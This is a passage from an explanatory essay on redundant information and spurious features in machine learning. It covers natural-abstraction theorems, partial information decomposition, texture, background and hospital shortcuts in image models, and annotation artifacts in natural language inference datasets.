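| About the animal | 0.36 bits | 1 bit |

So the spurious feature satisfies the redundancy condition much better than the core feature. In the first collection, the animal appeared redundant mostly because of its link to the ground. Two patches showed the animal, and the rest of the photograph contained information about it only through the ground. We would need measurements to know how closely real photographs resemble this toy version.

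If we take two patches as the parts, the theorem implies that an exact mediator leaves at most $2 \times 0.14 = 0.28$ bits of uncertainty about the ground. Grouping patches, as Wentworth and Lorell recommend for rolls of a die, gives a tighter bound. If each half of the photograph has three patches whose errors are independent, each half leaves about 0.008 bits of uncertainty. The mediator then leaves at most 0.02 bits, so for practical purposes it contains the ground.

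However, a mediator for the whole photograph also has to contain the animal. Knowing the mediator makes all the patches independent, including the two that show the animal. If either of those two patches is enough to tell a cow from a camel, then the animal is a redund over that pair, and by the same theorem the mediator determines it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to choose the background over the animal. To single out the background, we have to require information that is present in every patch.

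*Natural Abstractions* describes an earlier definition of Wentworth's, in which we erase a random patch of a photograph, redraw it to fit all the others, and repeat this many times. The information that survives is the redundant information. In the toy photograph the animal survives, because whenever we redraw one of its patches the other still shows it. If we redraw several patches at a time, we will sooner or later erase both, and the new animal will be whatever the ground suggests. The ground lasts far longer, so for photographs like these the stricter version keeps the pasture but not the cow. Chan, Lang and Jenner think the stricter version is the one we want in practice, since one other copy is a very loose standard for redundancy.

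### Is the ground also a mediator?

A natural latent must also account for everything the patches share, and the ground in the toy photograph does not. If we know that the ground is grass, there is still a 5 percent chance that the animal is a camel rather than a cow. Both animal patches show which animal it is, so they still share 0.29 bits of information. If the ground and the animal matched only half the time, those two patches would share a full bit.

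Adding the animal to the latent variable fixes this, because the pair "ground and animal" is a mediator in the toy example. But the pair isn't a redund, because most patches don't show the animal. So the photograph as a whole has no good natural latent. If we leave out the two patches that show the animal, the ground is an approximate natural latent over the rest.

In a real photograph, even these remaining patches would be dependent given that the ground is grass, because they share the shade of the grass, the weather, the time of day, the focus and the camera's processing. A mediator would have to include all of these, plus anything shared only by neighbouring patches, such as a fence that runs through two of them. Grass by itself is therefore better described as a redund, one component of a full model of the photograph. That is enough for the theorem, which needs only some mediator and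 some redund, and they can be different variables.

### Redundant information about the label

Everything so far leaves out the label. Partial information decomposition brings it in, and it corresponds to the sense of redundancy in which two features duplicate each other. It starts with the mutual information $I(Y; A, B)$, the amount by which two features $A$ and $B$ together reduce our uncertainty about a label $Y$, and splits it into four parts:

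$$I(Y; A, B) = \text{Red} + \text{Uni}(A) + \text{Uni}(B) + \text{Syn}.$$

Given two features, redundant information is available from either one, unique information is available from only one, and synergistic information requires both together, as when decrypting a message takes two keys.

*Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one bit each of unique, redundant and synergistic information. The target is the outcome of three fair coin flips. Observer $A$ sees the first flip, the second flip, and whether the third matches a separate fourth flip. Observer $B$ sees the second and fourth flips. The first flip is unique to $A$, and the second is redundant because both observers see it. The third is synergistic because neither observer alone knows anything about it, but together they can work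 it out. No information about the target is unique to $B$.

*A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information* (2024) notes that standard information theory does not determine the sizes of the four parts, so researchers have to add assumptions, and some natural ones fail. In *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*, Banerjee and Griffith (2015) proved that if the two features are independent, no measure of redundancy based on their common information can keep all four parts nonnegative. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he does not find the framework useful for his purposes because it deals with a few variables at a time. He is interested in systems with very many variables, where he expects a good definition to be possible.

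The framework is still attractive for spurious features because it can separate cases that simpler measures merge. A common measure of a feature is how much it adds to what we already know from the others. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) shows that this quantity, the conditional mutual information, is the sum of the feature's unique information and the synergistic information. A background could therefore score well because it predicts the label by itself, or because it helps us interpret something in the foreground.

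Halder and colleagues proposed to measure the spuriousness of a dataset by the unique information in its spurious features. If $F$ is the core feature and $B$ the spurious one, their measure is

$$\text{Uni}(Y\!:\!B \mid F) = \min_{Q} I_Q(Y; B \mid F).$$

The minimum is taken over all possible datasets $Q$ in which the background and the foreground are each related to the label exactly as in the real dataset, but may be related to each other in any way. The measure is what the background adds in the dataset where it adds least. It is zero exactly when we could turn the foreground, perhaps with some added randomness, into a substitute that predicts the label just as well as the background does. When it is above zero, no such substitute exists, and Halder and colleagues argue that this pushes a model towards the background.

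They tested the idea on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The background had 0.167 bits of unique information, and a network trained on the pictures had only 30 percent accuracy on its worst group. When they balanced the groups, the unique information fell to 0.0001 bits and worst-group accuracy rose to 87 percent. Blending land and water into a single background gave similar improvements.

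The direction of these results fits the proposal, but their sizes are harder to interpret. Dominoes 1.0, a dataset that stacks handwritten digits on pictures of cars and trucks, had 0.173 bits of unique information in its spurious part, slightly more than Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 91 percent. The measure therefore seems more useful for comparing versions of one dataset than for comparing different datasets.

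In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label, so the background adds nothing to a perfect view of the bird, and the background's true unique information should be zero however unbalanced the dataset is. Halder and colleagues got a positive number because they first compressed each foreground and background into a cluster label. By their figures, the foreground clusters in the unbalanced data contained under 0.01 bits about the kind of bird, so the compression had already removed almost everything that distinguishes a duck from a sparrow.

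The same thing happens with the cows and camels. If the animal determines the label and the ground matches it 95 percent of the time, the ground carries 0.71 bits about the label, all redundant with the animal. The animal carries another 0.29 bits of unique information, and the ground carries none. But suppose an observer can identify the animal correctly only 80 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to the ground. The ground now has 0.44 bits of unique information, although the photographs are the same. The measure captures how much the background helps a learner that sees the foreground poorly. This is useful to know because real networks may well be such learners early in training, but it isn't a property of the dataset alone.

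Halder and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. Someone has to identify the core and spurious features beforehand, and small changes to the data can alter the results greatly. They have since revised the proposal in *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), which compares several candidate measures, uses counterexamples to show what each one misses, and introduces a new measure and tests it on six benchmarks.

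### How the choice of parts changes the answer

The definitions of mediator and redund both require a system already divided into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner object that a different division can create or destroy redundancy. Merging two variables into one, or adding a copy of a variable, is enough.

Their more interesting example has two particles on a line. We know that both are on the same side of zero, but not which side. If we describe the system by the two positions, the side is redundantly encoded, because either position reveals it. But we could just as well describe the system by the centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Then only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the redundancy is gone even though the particles haven't moved. Physicists use both descriptions, and it's unclear why either should count as the correct one.

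Photographs have the same ambiguity. We can describe a picture as a list of patches, or as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad gradients to fine detail, which is how many image formats encode small blocks. In the second description, a single component for each colour channel holds the average colour of the whole picture. The green of a pasture, which appears in nearly every patch, is then mostly in those components, while the texture of the grass is still spread over many.

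Wentworth replied that the world itself determines the right division. Physical influences act locally, so there is a strongly preferred way to divide the world into small neighbouring regions of space and time. Variables that mix the states of five distant regions make little sense, and an agent won't normally perceive the world that way. We can describe each region however we like without changing which information the regions share.

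One of the three critics was not persuaded, arguing that the centre of mass and the distances from it are a reasonable way to describe many particles, even though the centre of mass involves all of them. The critic added that a long series of local changes of description can add up to one that mixes many distant regions.

For photographs, Wentworth's reply is fairly convincing, since a camera's sensor is a grid in space and many vision networks start by processing small neighbourhoods of pixels. But it doesn't exclude artifacts, because backgrounds, lighting and camera tints are redundant across these same small regions of space. The preferred division into parts also belongs to the scene in front of the camera, and the lens and processing software add links between regions of the image that were not in the scene.

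Different features are redundant when we divide the data into whole photographs instead of patches. If one photograph shows a cow in a pasture and another shows the same cow on a beach, we can recognise the cow from either, so the animal is redundant across the pair. The ground is not, because the ground in one picture is no guide to the ground in the other. Both divisions respect locality, since the two photographs occupy different places and times. Locality alone therefore doesn't determine whether to look for what the patches of one picture share or for what many pictures of one animal share.

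None of this refutes the natural abstraction hypothesis. As Chan, Lang and Jenner set it out, every natural abstraction is a function of redundant information, but not every such function is a natural abstraction. For example, the speed and temperature of a rotating gear are both redundant, since we can estimate either from any small patch of metal. Three times the speed plus twice the temperature is also redundant, but nobody expects minds to converge on that quantity.

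A full model might then contain a redundant artifact without representing it as a separate concept, as with the gear's odd mixture. The theorems do not settle this, because they describe all the redundant information at once and give no rule for dividing it into concepts. But the comparison looks weak for many artifacts. Grass, a hospital's identity and the make of a camera are simple, named categories, and if they are redundant in the data, there is as much reason for a learner to represent them separately as there is for the gear's speed.

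## How redundantly images carry texture, background and site of origin

Researchers can measure redundancy in a real image by discarding most of the image and checking what a network still recovers from the rest. If almost any small piece reveals a feature, the feature is close to a redund. If a network has to pool hundreds of pieces, the evidence is widespread, but no single piece is enough to identify the feature. Many of the experiments pool the pieces, so they are weaker evidence of redundancy than they first appear.

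### Texture in small patches

The best-known experiment of this kind uses BagNets, networks that can only use small patches of a picture. Brendel and Bethge built them by modifying ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019). The pictures are 224 pixels on each side and the patches are 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide, so the largest patch covers about 2 percent of a picture. A BagNet scores every patch for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, averages the scores over the picture and picks the class with the highest average. It ignores how the patches are arranged, so five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

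ImageNet researchers often count a network as correct if the right class is among its top five predictions. By that measure, the BagNet with 33-pixel patches reached 87.6 percent accuracy and the one with 17-pixel patches reached 80.5 percent.

Many patches together can identify an animal even when each one alone is a weak clue. Suppose a picture has 1,000 patches, and each gives an independent clue, right 55 percent of the time, about whether the animal is a cow or a camel. A majority vote is then right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but any single patch only reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.99 bits. Real patches overlap and make related errors, so pooling them helps less than this. But Brendel and Bethge also think that networks combine a large number of fairly weak local clues, which is much closer to this example than to redundant encoding, where one patch would be enough.

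Some of the most useful patches had little to do with the object. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

Small patches also contain eyes, legs and edges, so we can't tell from BagNets alone how much texture contributes to classification. To test this, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the large outlines but replaces the surface patterns. They then trained and tested networks on the repainted pictures.

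| Network | Top-5 accuracy, original pictures | Top-5 accuracy, repainted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Full ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The smaller the patch, the more accuracy the network lost. Most of the information a tiny patch carries about the object is therefore in the surface pattern, or at least in fine detail that repainting destroys.

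We should expect this from how researchers define texture. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes. By either definition, any reasonably large patch of an elephant's skin shows the same texture as the next. Texture is almost by definition redundant across the surface it covers, but it is redundant across the whole picture only if that surface fills the frame.

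### Do networks prefer texture to shape?

How much a network relies on texture is separate from how much texture the pictures contain. To test reliance, Geirhos and colleagues used an algorithm called style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. People and networks classified 1,280 of these pictures. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time and ResNet-50 22.1 percent. After training on pictures altered by style transfer, the same architecture chose the shape 81 percent of the time, so its preference depended heavily on the training data.

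Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test favoured texture. Style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object. In a picture of a cat with elephant skin, a network that adds up local evidence gets elephant skin from the whole picture, but the cat's outline only from around the cat. If they are right, the networks may have classified by texture partly because the test pictures carried it redundantly. Burgert and colleagues also object that the surfaces contained colours and bits of contour, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

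In their own test, Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83 percent when they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles, which breaks up an object's overall shape. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up the object's parts, the network kept only 28 percent, while people kept 76 percent. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. A modern training recipe raised the share of accuracy it kept on the six-by-six grid from 28 to 62 percent without changing the architecture.

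The result counts against the idea that ResNet-50 uses only repeating patterns, which would survive inside each tile. But it is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. By the researchers' own measure, this kind of smoothing leaves about half the texture in place. The six-by-six tiles are also only about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them puts a seam through all but about one in forty 33-pixel patches. The drop to 28 percent is therefore compatible with a network that uses nothing larger than a BagNet's patch, provided it uses edges and parts as well as surface pattern.

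Kim and colleagues found other faults in the original test. People often disagreed about which texture a picture contained. The score is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. Kim and colleagues made separate, cleaner pictures of shapes and textures and measured how highly a network ranked the right class for each. On this test, texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures. But the new test doesn't force a choice between the two cues, so the numbers don't measure quite the same thing.

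Vision-language models rely more on shape than ResNet-50 does. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of these models on the original conflict pictures. When answering multiple-choice questions, the models went by shape in 52.9 to 73.8 percent of cases. The researchers could lower the figure to 49 percent or raise it to 72 percent by changing the prompt. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks still mostly go by texture, and that training with language shifts them towards shape.

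In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) reduced pictures to white silhouettes on black and asked 26 vision-language models to name the object. On 1,160 Pokémon, accuracy fell from 79 to 49 percent for GPT-4.1, from 65 to 53 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 78 to 23 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of texture, but a silhouette also lacks colour, background and every edge inside the outline. The outline is enough for some objects. On a collection of thin objects, 16 open-weight models averaged 47.5 percent with full pictures and 46.5 percent with silhouettes.

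The critics have made a good case that the original test exaggerated texture bias, but they haven't shown that pictures contain little texture or that texture is useless. When Burgert and colleagues removed two cues at once, networks did best with shape alone, worse with texture alone, and very badly with colour alone. The order depends on the subject. Networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures relied much more on texture, probably because classes such as fields and residential areas look like textures from above.

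### Backgrounds with the object removed

In the standard background experiment, researchers remove the object from a picture and keep the rest. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) with ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. Networks trained only on the backgrounds correctly classified the missing object in roughly 40 to 50 percent of new pictures, while guessing would be right in 11 percent.

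The researchers also pasted objects onto new backgrounds. Networks did worse when the background came from a random class than when it came from another picture of the object's own class. When the researchers chose backgrounds to cause the most errors, networks misclassified up to 87.5 percent of the objects they could otherwise classify correctly. More accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds.

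Xiao and colleagues measured how well a whole background predicts the object, but did not test how well a single patch reveals the background. The camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues gives a hint that a patch might reveal it, because even pictures cropped to the animal may have kept some trace of the location.

Not every network uses an available background. Brendel and Bethge's evidence maps showed that BagNets made little use of the forest behind a deer.

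More recent models still have trouble when the scene and the object conflict. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested models on 6,874 pictures in which the contents of a scene form one of 16 shapes. Most of the models reported the scene about 60 percent of the time. GPT-4o named the hidden shape in 15 percent of the pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21 percent, even though both were prompted to look for it. Newer models have since replaced these two and may do better.

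These pictures resemble the last section's toy photograph, in which the ground fills nearly every patch and the animal only two. The scene is visible almost everywhere, while the shape depends on how the parts are arranged. But the test involves no correlation between scenes and shapes that the models could have learned, so it shows which feature dominates their answers, not whether they have learned a shortcut.

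Training can change which feature dominates. Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures that began blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually became sharper, as a child's vision does. It identified the shape in 36 percent of test pictures and the scene in 20 percent, while an ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 9 percent.

*SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) tests learned correlations in audio by mixing sounds such as coughing with backgrounds such as church bells. Models learned each class from a few examples with particular backgrounds, and many became much less accurate when the researchers changed the pairings. Large pretrained audio models had the same weakness, so the problem isn't limited to small networks.

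### Which hospital took the X-ray

The most direct evidence that single regions can reveal an artifact comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 of them from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained to classify the X-rays by source was correct for 99.95 percent of those from the NIH, 99.98 percent of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6 percent of those from Indiana.

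To locate this information, the researchers looked at the network's last convolutional layer, which divides an X-ray into a 7-by-7 grid of regions. They calculated the probability of each source from each region alone. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions gave NIH a probability of at least 95 percent. Counts for individual X-rays ranged from 21 to all 49. If those probabilities are accurate, a region that reaches 95 percent leaves at most 0.34 bits of uncertainty about which of the three sources the X-ray came from.

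By this measure, the source is an approximate redund over most of the image. However, the 49 regions aren't separate crops. By the last layer of a deep network, each region also contains information from well outside its own square, so one conspicuous mark could affect many regions. Training a network on isolated crops would be a stricter test.

Zech and colleagues found conspicuous marks, such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame to show left and right, which looks different at different hospitals. Other differences affected the whole picture. The network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images without error. The researchers later noticed that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's system stored its images with inverted colours, so that air looked white.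 Any patch with recognisable anatomy would reveal the inversion.

The source also strongly predicted the diagnosis, because 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of NIH's. About nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, while eight in ten of the other X-rays came from NIH. Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, without looking at the images, and got an AUC of 0.861, on the same scale used for the knee X-rays, where 0.5 is guessing.

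A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sources combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone, 0.733 on NIH's alone and 0.815 on Indiana's. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built training sets that differed only in those rates. With 5 percent pneumonia at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana's. With 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the same hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana's. The images contained traces of their hospital in both cases, but those traces became a harmful shortcut only when they predicted pneumonia.

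Patients' race is even harder to remove from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks that predicted patients' self-reported race from X-rays with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. The networks could still predict race from separate parts of the body and from heavily filtered images, including some in which people could make out almost nothing. Body-mass index and other obvious candidate explanations were poor predictors of race.

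Race is a fact about the patient, not a dataset artifact, but some of the evidence for it in an image may be an artifact. William Lotter, in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), found that how hospitals take and process x-rays affects networks' predictions of race. These settings may not fully explain the networks' success. Tissue slides and ordinary photographs also carry traces of their origin.

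### Correct labels are redundant too

Redundancy is not a sign of an artifact, as Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) show in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*. They divided pictures by frequency instead of by patch. Low frequencies are broad gradients of light and dark, and high frequencies are fine detail. They then trained a new network on only a single band of frequencies.

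Networks trained on any one frequency band exceeded 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet. One reached about 65 percent using images from a high band that people could not recognise. The pattern was similar for estimating depth, tracking motion and outlining objects in street scenes. Even randomly chosen frequencies containing less than 20 percent of the signal's power worked well.

Ramesh and colleagues also estimated how much information about the label different parts of the spectrum share, using the partial information decomposition described earlier. They found large amounts of redundant information and little unique information. But they assumed that images and labels follow a joint Gaussian distribution, in which case the redundant information is

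$$\text{Red} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}.$$

This formula gives the weaker of two parts zero unique information whatever the data, so the networks trained on single bands are better evidence.

Even when an image carries redundant information about its label, a network may not use that redundancy. When Ramesh and colleagues trained a network on complete ImageNet pictures and then removed the low frequencies from the test pictures, its accuracy fell to 0.1 percent, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The high frequencies still contained enough information to name most of the objects, but this network depended on the low ones, perhaps because large, coarse patterns are easier to learn.

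Artifacts and core features are both redundant because a single cause usually affects many pixels. A cow covers a whole area of the picture, its coat continues across its body, and its outline is visible in a blurred picture as well as a sharp one. A scanner's processing changes every pixel of an X-ray. We cannot tell from the number of affected pixels whether the cause has anything to do with the label we care about.

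### Cutting by patch and cutting by frequency

The two ways of dividing a picture can rank the same features in opposite orders. The Fourier transform, which splits a picture into frequencies, shows why. For a single row of $N$ pixels with brightness $x(k)$, the amount of frequency $\omega$ is

$$\hat{x}(\omega) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} x(k)\, e^{-2\pi i \omega k/N}.$$

Suppose the row is black except for one white pixel. The sum then has a single nonzero term, so $|\hat{x}(\omega)| = 1/N$ for every frequency, and the pixel appears in every band. Now suppose the row contains smooth, regular stripes, $x(k) = \cos(2\pi m k/N)$. The stripes appear in every patch of the row, but their transform is zero except at the frequencies $m$ and $-m$, which belong to the same band.

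A small marker in the corner of an X-ray is like the white pixel in that most patches don't contain it, but many frequency bands may carry some trace of it, especially the high ones, where natural images have little energy. A colour tint, by contrast, affects every patch but mostly occupies the lowest frequencies. Real fur and grass are less regular than the stripes, so they spread over more bands.

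An animal's outline is redundant across frequencies but not across patches. It appears as a blob in the low frequencies and a thin contour in the high ones, but a small patch contains only a short piece of it. A cow's outline therefore looks less redundant than the pasture if we divide the image into patches, though it may look just as redundant if we divide the image by frequency.

How we divide an X-ray affects what the theorem about mediators and redunds implies about its corner marker. If the marker can be identified from either the coarse or the fine band alone, any latent variable that accounts for everything the two bands share must determine the marker. If we instead divide the X-ray into patches and only one patch shows the marker, the theorem does not guarantee this.

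An artifact can be harmful even if it isn't redundant across patches. In *Localized Shortcut Removal*, Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) added a small dot to the pictures in CIFAR-10, with a different colour for each of the ten classes. A network trained on these pictures was 28.5 percent accurate on clean ones, compared with 75.1 percent for a network trained without the dots.

Redundancy may make an artifact harder to remove. Müller and colleagues trained a second network to find and paint over small regions that the classifier relied on too heavily. They tested it on pictures of geese and pelicans. A classifier trained without artifacts correctly classified 78.9 percent of the clean pictures.

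| Artifact in the training pictures | Accuracy on clean pictures without removal | With removal |
|---|---|---|
| Single logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Text watermark across the picture | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The two artifacts did about the same damage, but the method repaired much more of it when the artifact was in one place. Each figure averages only three runs, so the uncertainty is large. The method was designed for small artifacts and assumes that real features tend to be spread out and shortcuts confined to a small area. That is reasonable for logos and corner markers but wrong for textures, backgrounds and scanner settings, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

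The next table gives the result for each feature under the two divisions. Entries that no experiment has measured directly follow from the geometry above.

| Feature | Can most small patches reveal it? | Can most frequency bands reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Object's outline | No, each patch has only a piece | Yes, if its edges are sharp |
| Surface texture | Yes, within the surface | Depends on how regular the pattern is |
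| Background such as grass | Probably | Probably, through its colour and its fine detail |
| Hospital | Yes for most regions, though the regions tested overlap | Unknown, and likely to vary with the trace |
| Patient's race | Yes, in the parts of the body tested | Yes |
| Colour tint | Yes | No, mainly the lowest |
| Marker in one corner | No | Probably many of them, faintly |

Textures, backgrounds and hospital traces are therefore all redundant in a loose sense, because evidence for them is spread over much of the image. They are redundant in a stricter sense if a single patch is enough to identify them. There is good though imperfect evidence that this is true of hospitals. It is close to true by definition for texture, but only for patches within the surface. For backgrounds it is a plausible guess.

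## Annotation shortcuts in text

Researchers have studied annotators' wording habits most closely in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it can't be true, and "neutral" if it might be true.

The two best-known datasets are SNLI, with about 550,000 sentence pairs, and the more varied MultiNLI. To build SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men. The entailment was a vaguer version that mentioned at least three people. The neutral hypothesis added a motive, helping to provide for her family, and the contradiction added the word "not". Workers repeatedly used strategies like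 these.

### Labels without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured how well these habits predict the label by training a classifier on the hypothesis alone. It was right 67 percent of the time on SNLI and about 53 percent on MultiNLI. Without the premise, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 34 percent of the time on SNLI and 35 percent on MultiNLI.

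That classifier used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used a neural network that processes the whole sentence in order. It scored only slightly higher on SNLI, at 69 percent.

Many of the telltale words are easy to explain. "Animal" and "outdoors" suggest entailment because workers replaced specific words with general ones. "Tall", "sad" and "because" suggest a neutral hypothesis, since they add details that the caption leaves open. In the counts by Poliak and colleagues, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88 percent of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping", probably because someone who is asleep can't be doing almost any activity shown in a photograph. The instructions probably made these habits worse, since their sample entailment for a caption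 about two dogs in a field was "There are animals outdoors."

The classifier had to combine many clues to reach 67 percent, much as BagNets combine many patches of a picture, because even the most telling words are fairly rare. Each of the five words most typical of contradictions in SNLI appears in at most about 3 percent of contradictions.

To test whether ordinary models also rely on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Three models that saw both sentences scored 92 to 93 percent on the easy SNLI pairs but only 69 to 73 percent on the hard ones. This gap suggests that all three used the clues, but it isn't conclusive, because the easy pairs may also require simpler reasoning. For example, a model could label a pair correctly by inferring that a dog is an animal,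 even if the word "animal" alone also predicts the label.

Not every success without the premise is due to an artifact. Poliak and colleagues trained a network on hypotheses alone, and it did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. In one of the six, the hypotheses made claims such as that the experts in some event were sentient. The network was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the most common label. It had probably learned a fact about the world, that experts are sentient and campaigns are not.

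### Which of the clues are redundant?

All these clues are redundant across examples and with the core feature, which here is the logical relation between the two sentences. Redundancy across the parts of one input is a separate property.

If each word counts as a part, "nobody" is like the marker in the corner of an X-ray. It appears in one place, and if it is removed, the remaining words may contain no evidence that it was there.

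In SNLI, the length of a hypothesis is a clue to its label. About half the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. A long sentence is still long if we remove a word, so the clue survives a good deal of deletion. But length is a property of the whole sentence, and no single word reveals it, so it isn't redundantly encoded across the words.

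Grammar can be a clue too. Poliak and colleagues examined a dataset made by automatically replacing words in existing sentences. Of 50 hypotheses that their network had correctly labelled as entailed, 88 percent were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed. This kind of error can usually be spotted from a few neighbouring words. A writer's general style would be closer to a redund, since several separate phrases might each reveal it.

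Word overlap is a relation between the premise and the hypothesis, so it can't be detected from either one alone. In partial information decomposition, this kind of information is called synergistic. In SNLI, 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of other hypotheses. If the three labels are equally common, about 96 percent of hypotheses that use only the premise's words are entailed.

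| Clue | What a model needs to see |
|---|---|
| A word such as "nobody" | That one word |
| Grammatical error | A few neighbouring words |
| Sentence length | Most of the hypothesis |
| General style | Probably any of several phrases |
| Word overlap | Both sentences |

Apart from general style, none of these clues is close to a redund, yet models learn them. Many models can therefore share an artifact that isn't redundant across the parts of an input. It may be enough that the artifact recurs across examples and predicts the label.

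### Four architectures, one shortcut

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models rely on overlap. They wrote HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which three overlap rules often give the wrong answer.

| Rule: the premise entails any hypothesis that is... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
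| an unbroken run of the premise's words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The rules work well on ordinary data. MultiNLI's training set has 2,158 pairs that support the first rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89 percent of the time when it applies. About half the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could keep the first rule and handle these exceptions with another shortcut based on negation.

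The researchers trained four models on MultiNLI. One ignored word order, one read the words in sequence, one used a diagram of each sentence's grammar, and the fourth was BERT, a leading pretrained language model at the time. All four did well on ordinary test pairs. On the HANS pairs where the rules fail, most of their scores were below 10 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The model that ignores word order could not have avoided this failure, since it can't distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor". The other three could have done better. BERT scored 0 percent when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, although earlier research had found that it could handle grammar that depends on telling them apart. BERT probably had the necessary information but didn't use it for this task. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training set made the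 failures less severe, so the original training data were at least partly responsible.

### A hundred runs of one network

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested whether every run of a single architecture takes the shortcut, as we might expect if all four architectures took it. They trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

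On ordinary test pairs the runs were almost identical, with accuracies between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. They even made many of the same mistakes, and all 100 mislabelled the same 526 of 9,815 pairs. HANS revealed large differences:

| Test pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS pairs where the first overlap rule fails | 5% | 55% | 28% |
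| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Of these, passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Even the best run was barely above chance on the second row, so every run relied on the shortcut to some extent. Some relied on it much more than others, except on passive sentences, where all of them failed.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that these 100 runs fall into two groups. They took the weights of two trained networks, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and tested the networks that lie between them:

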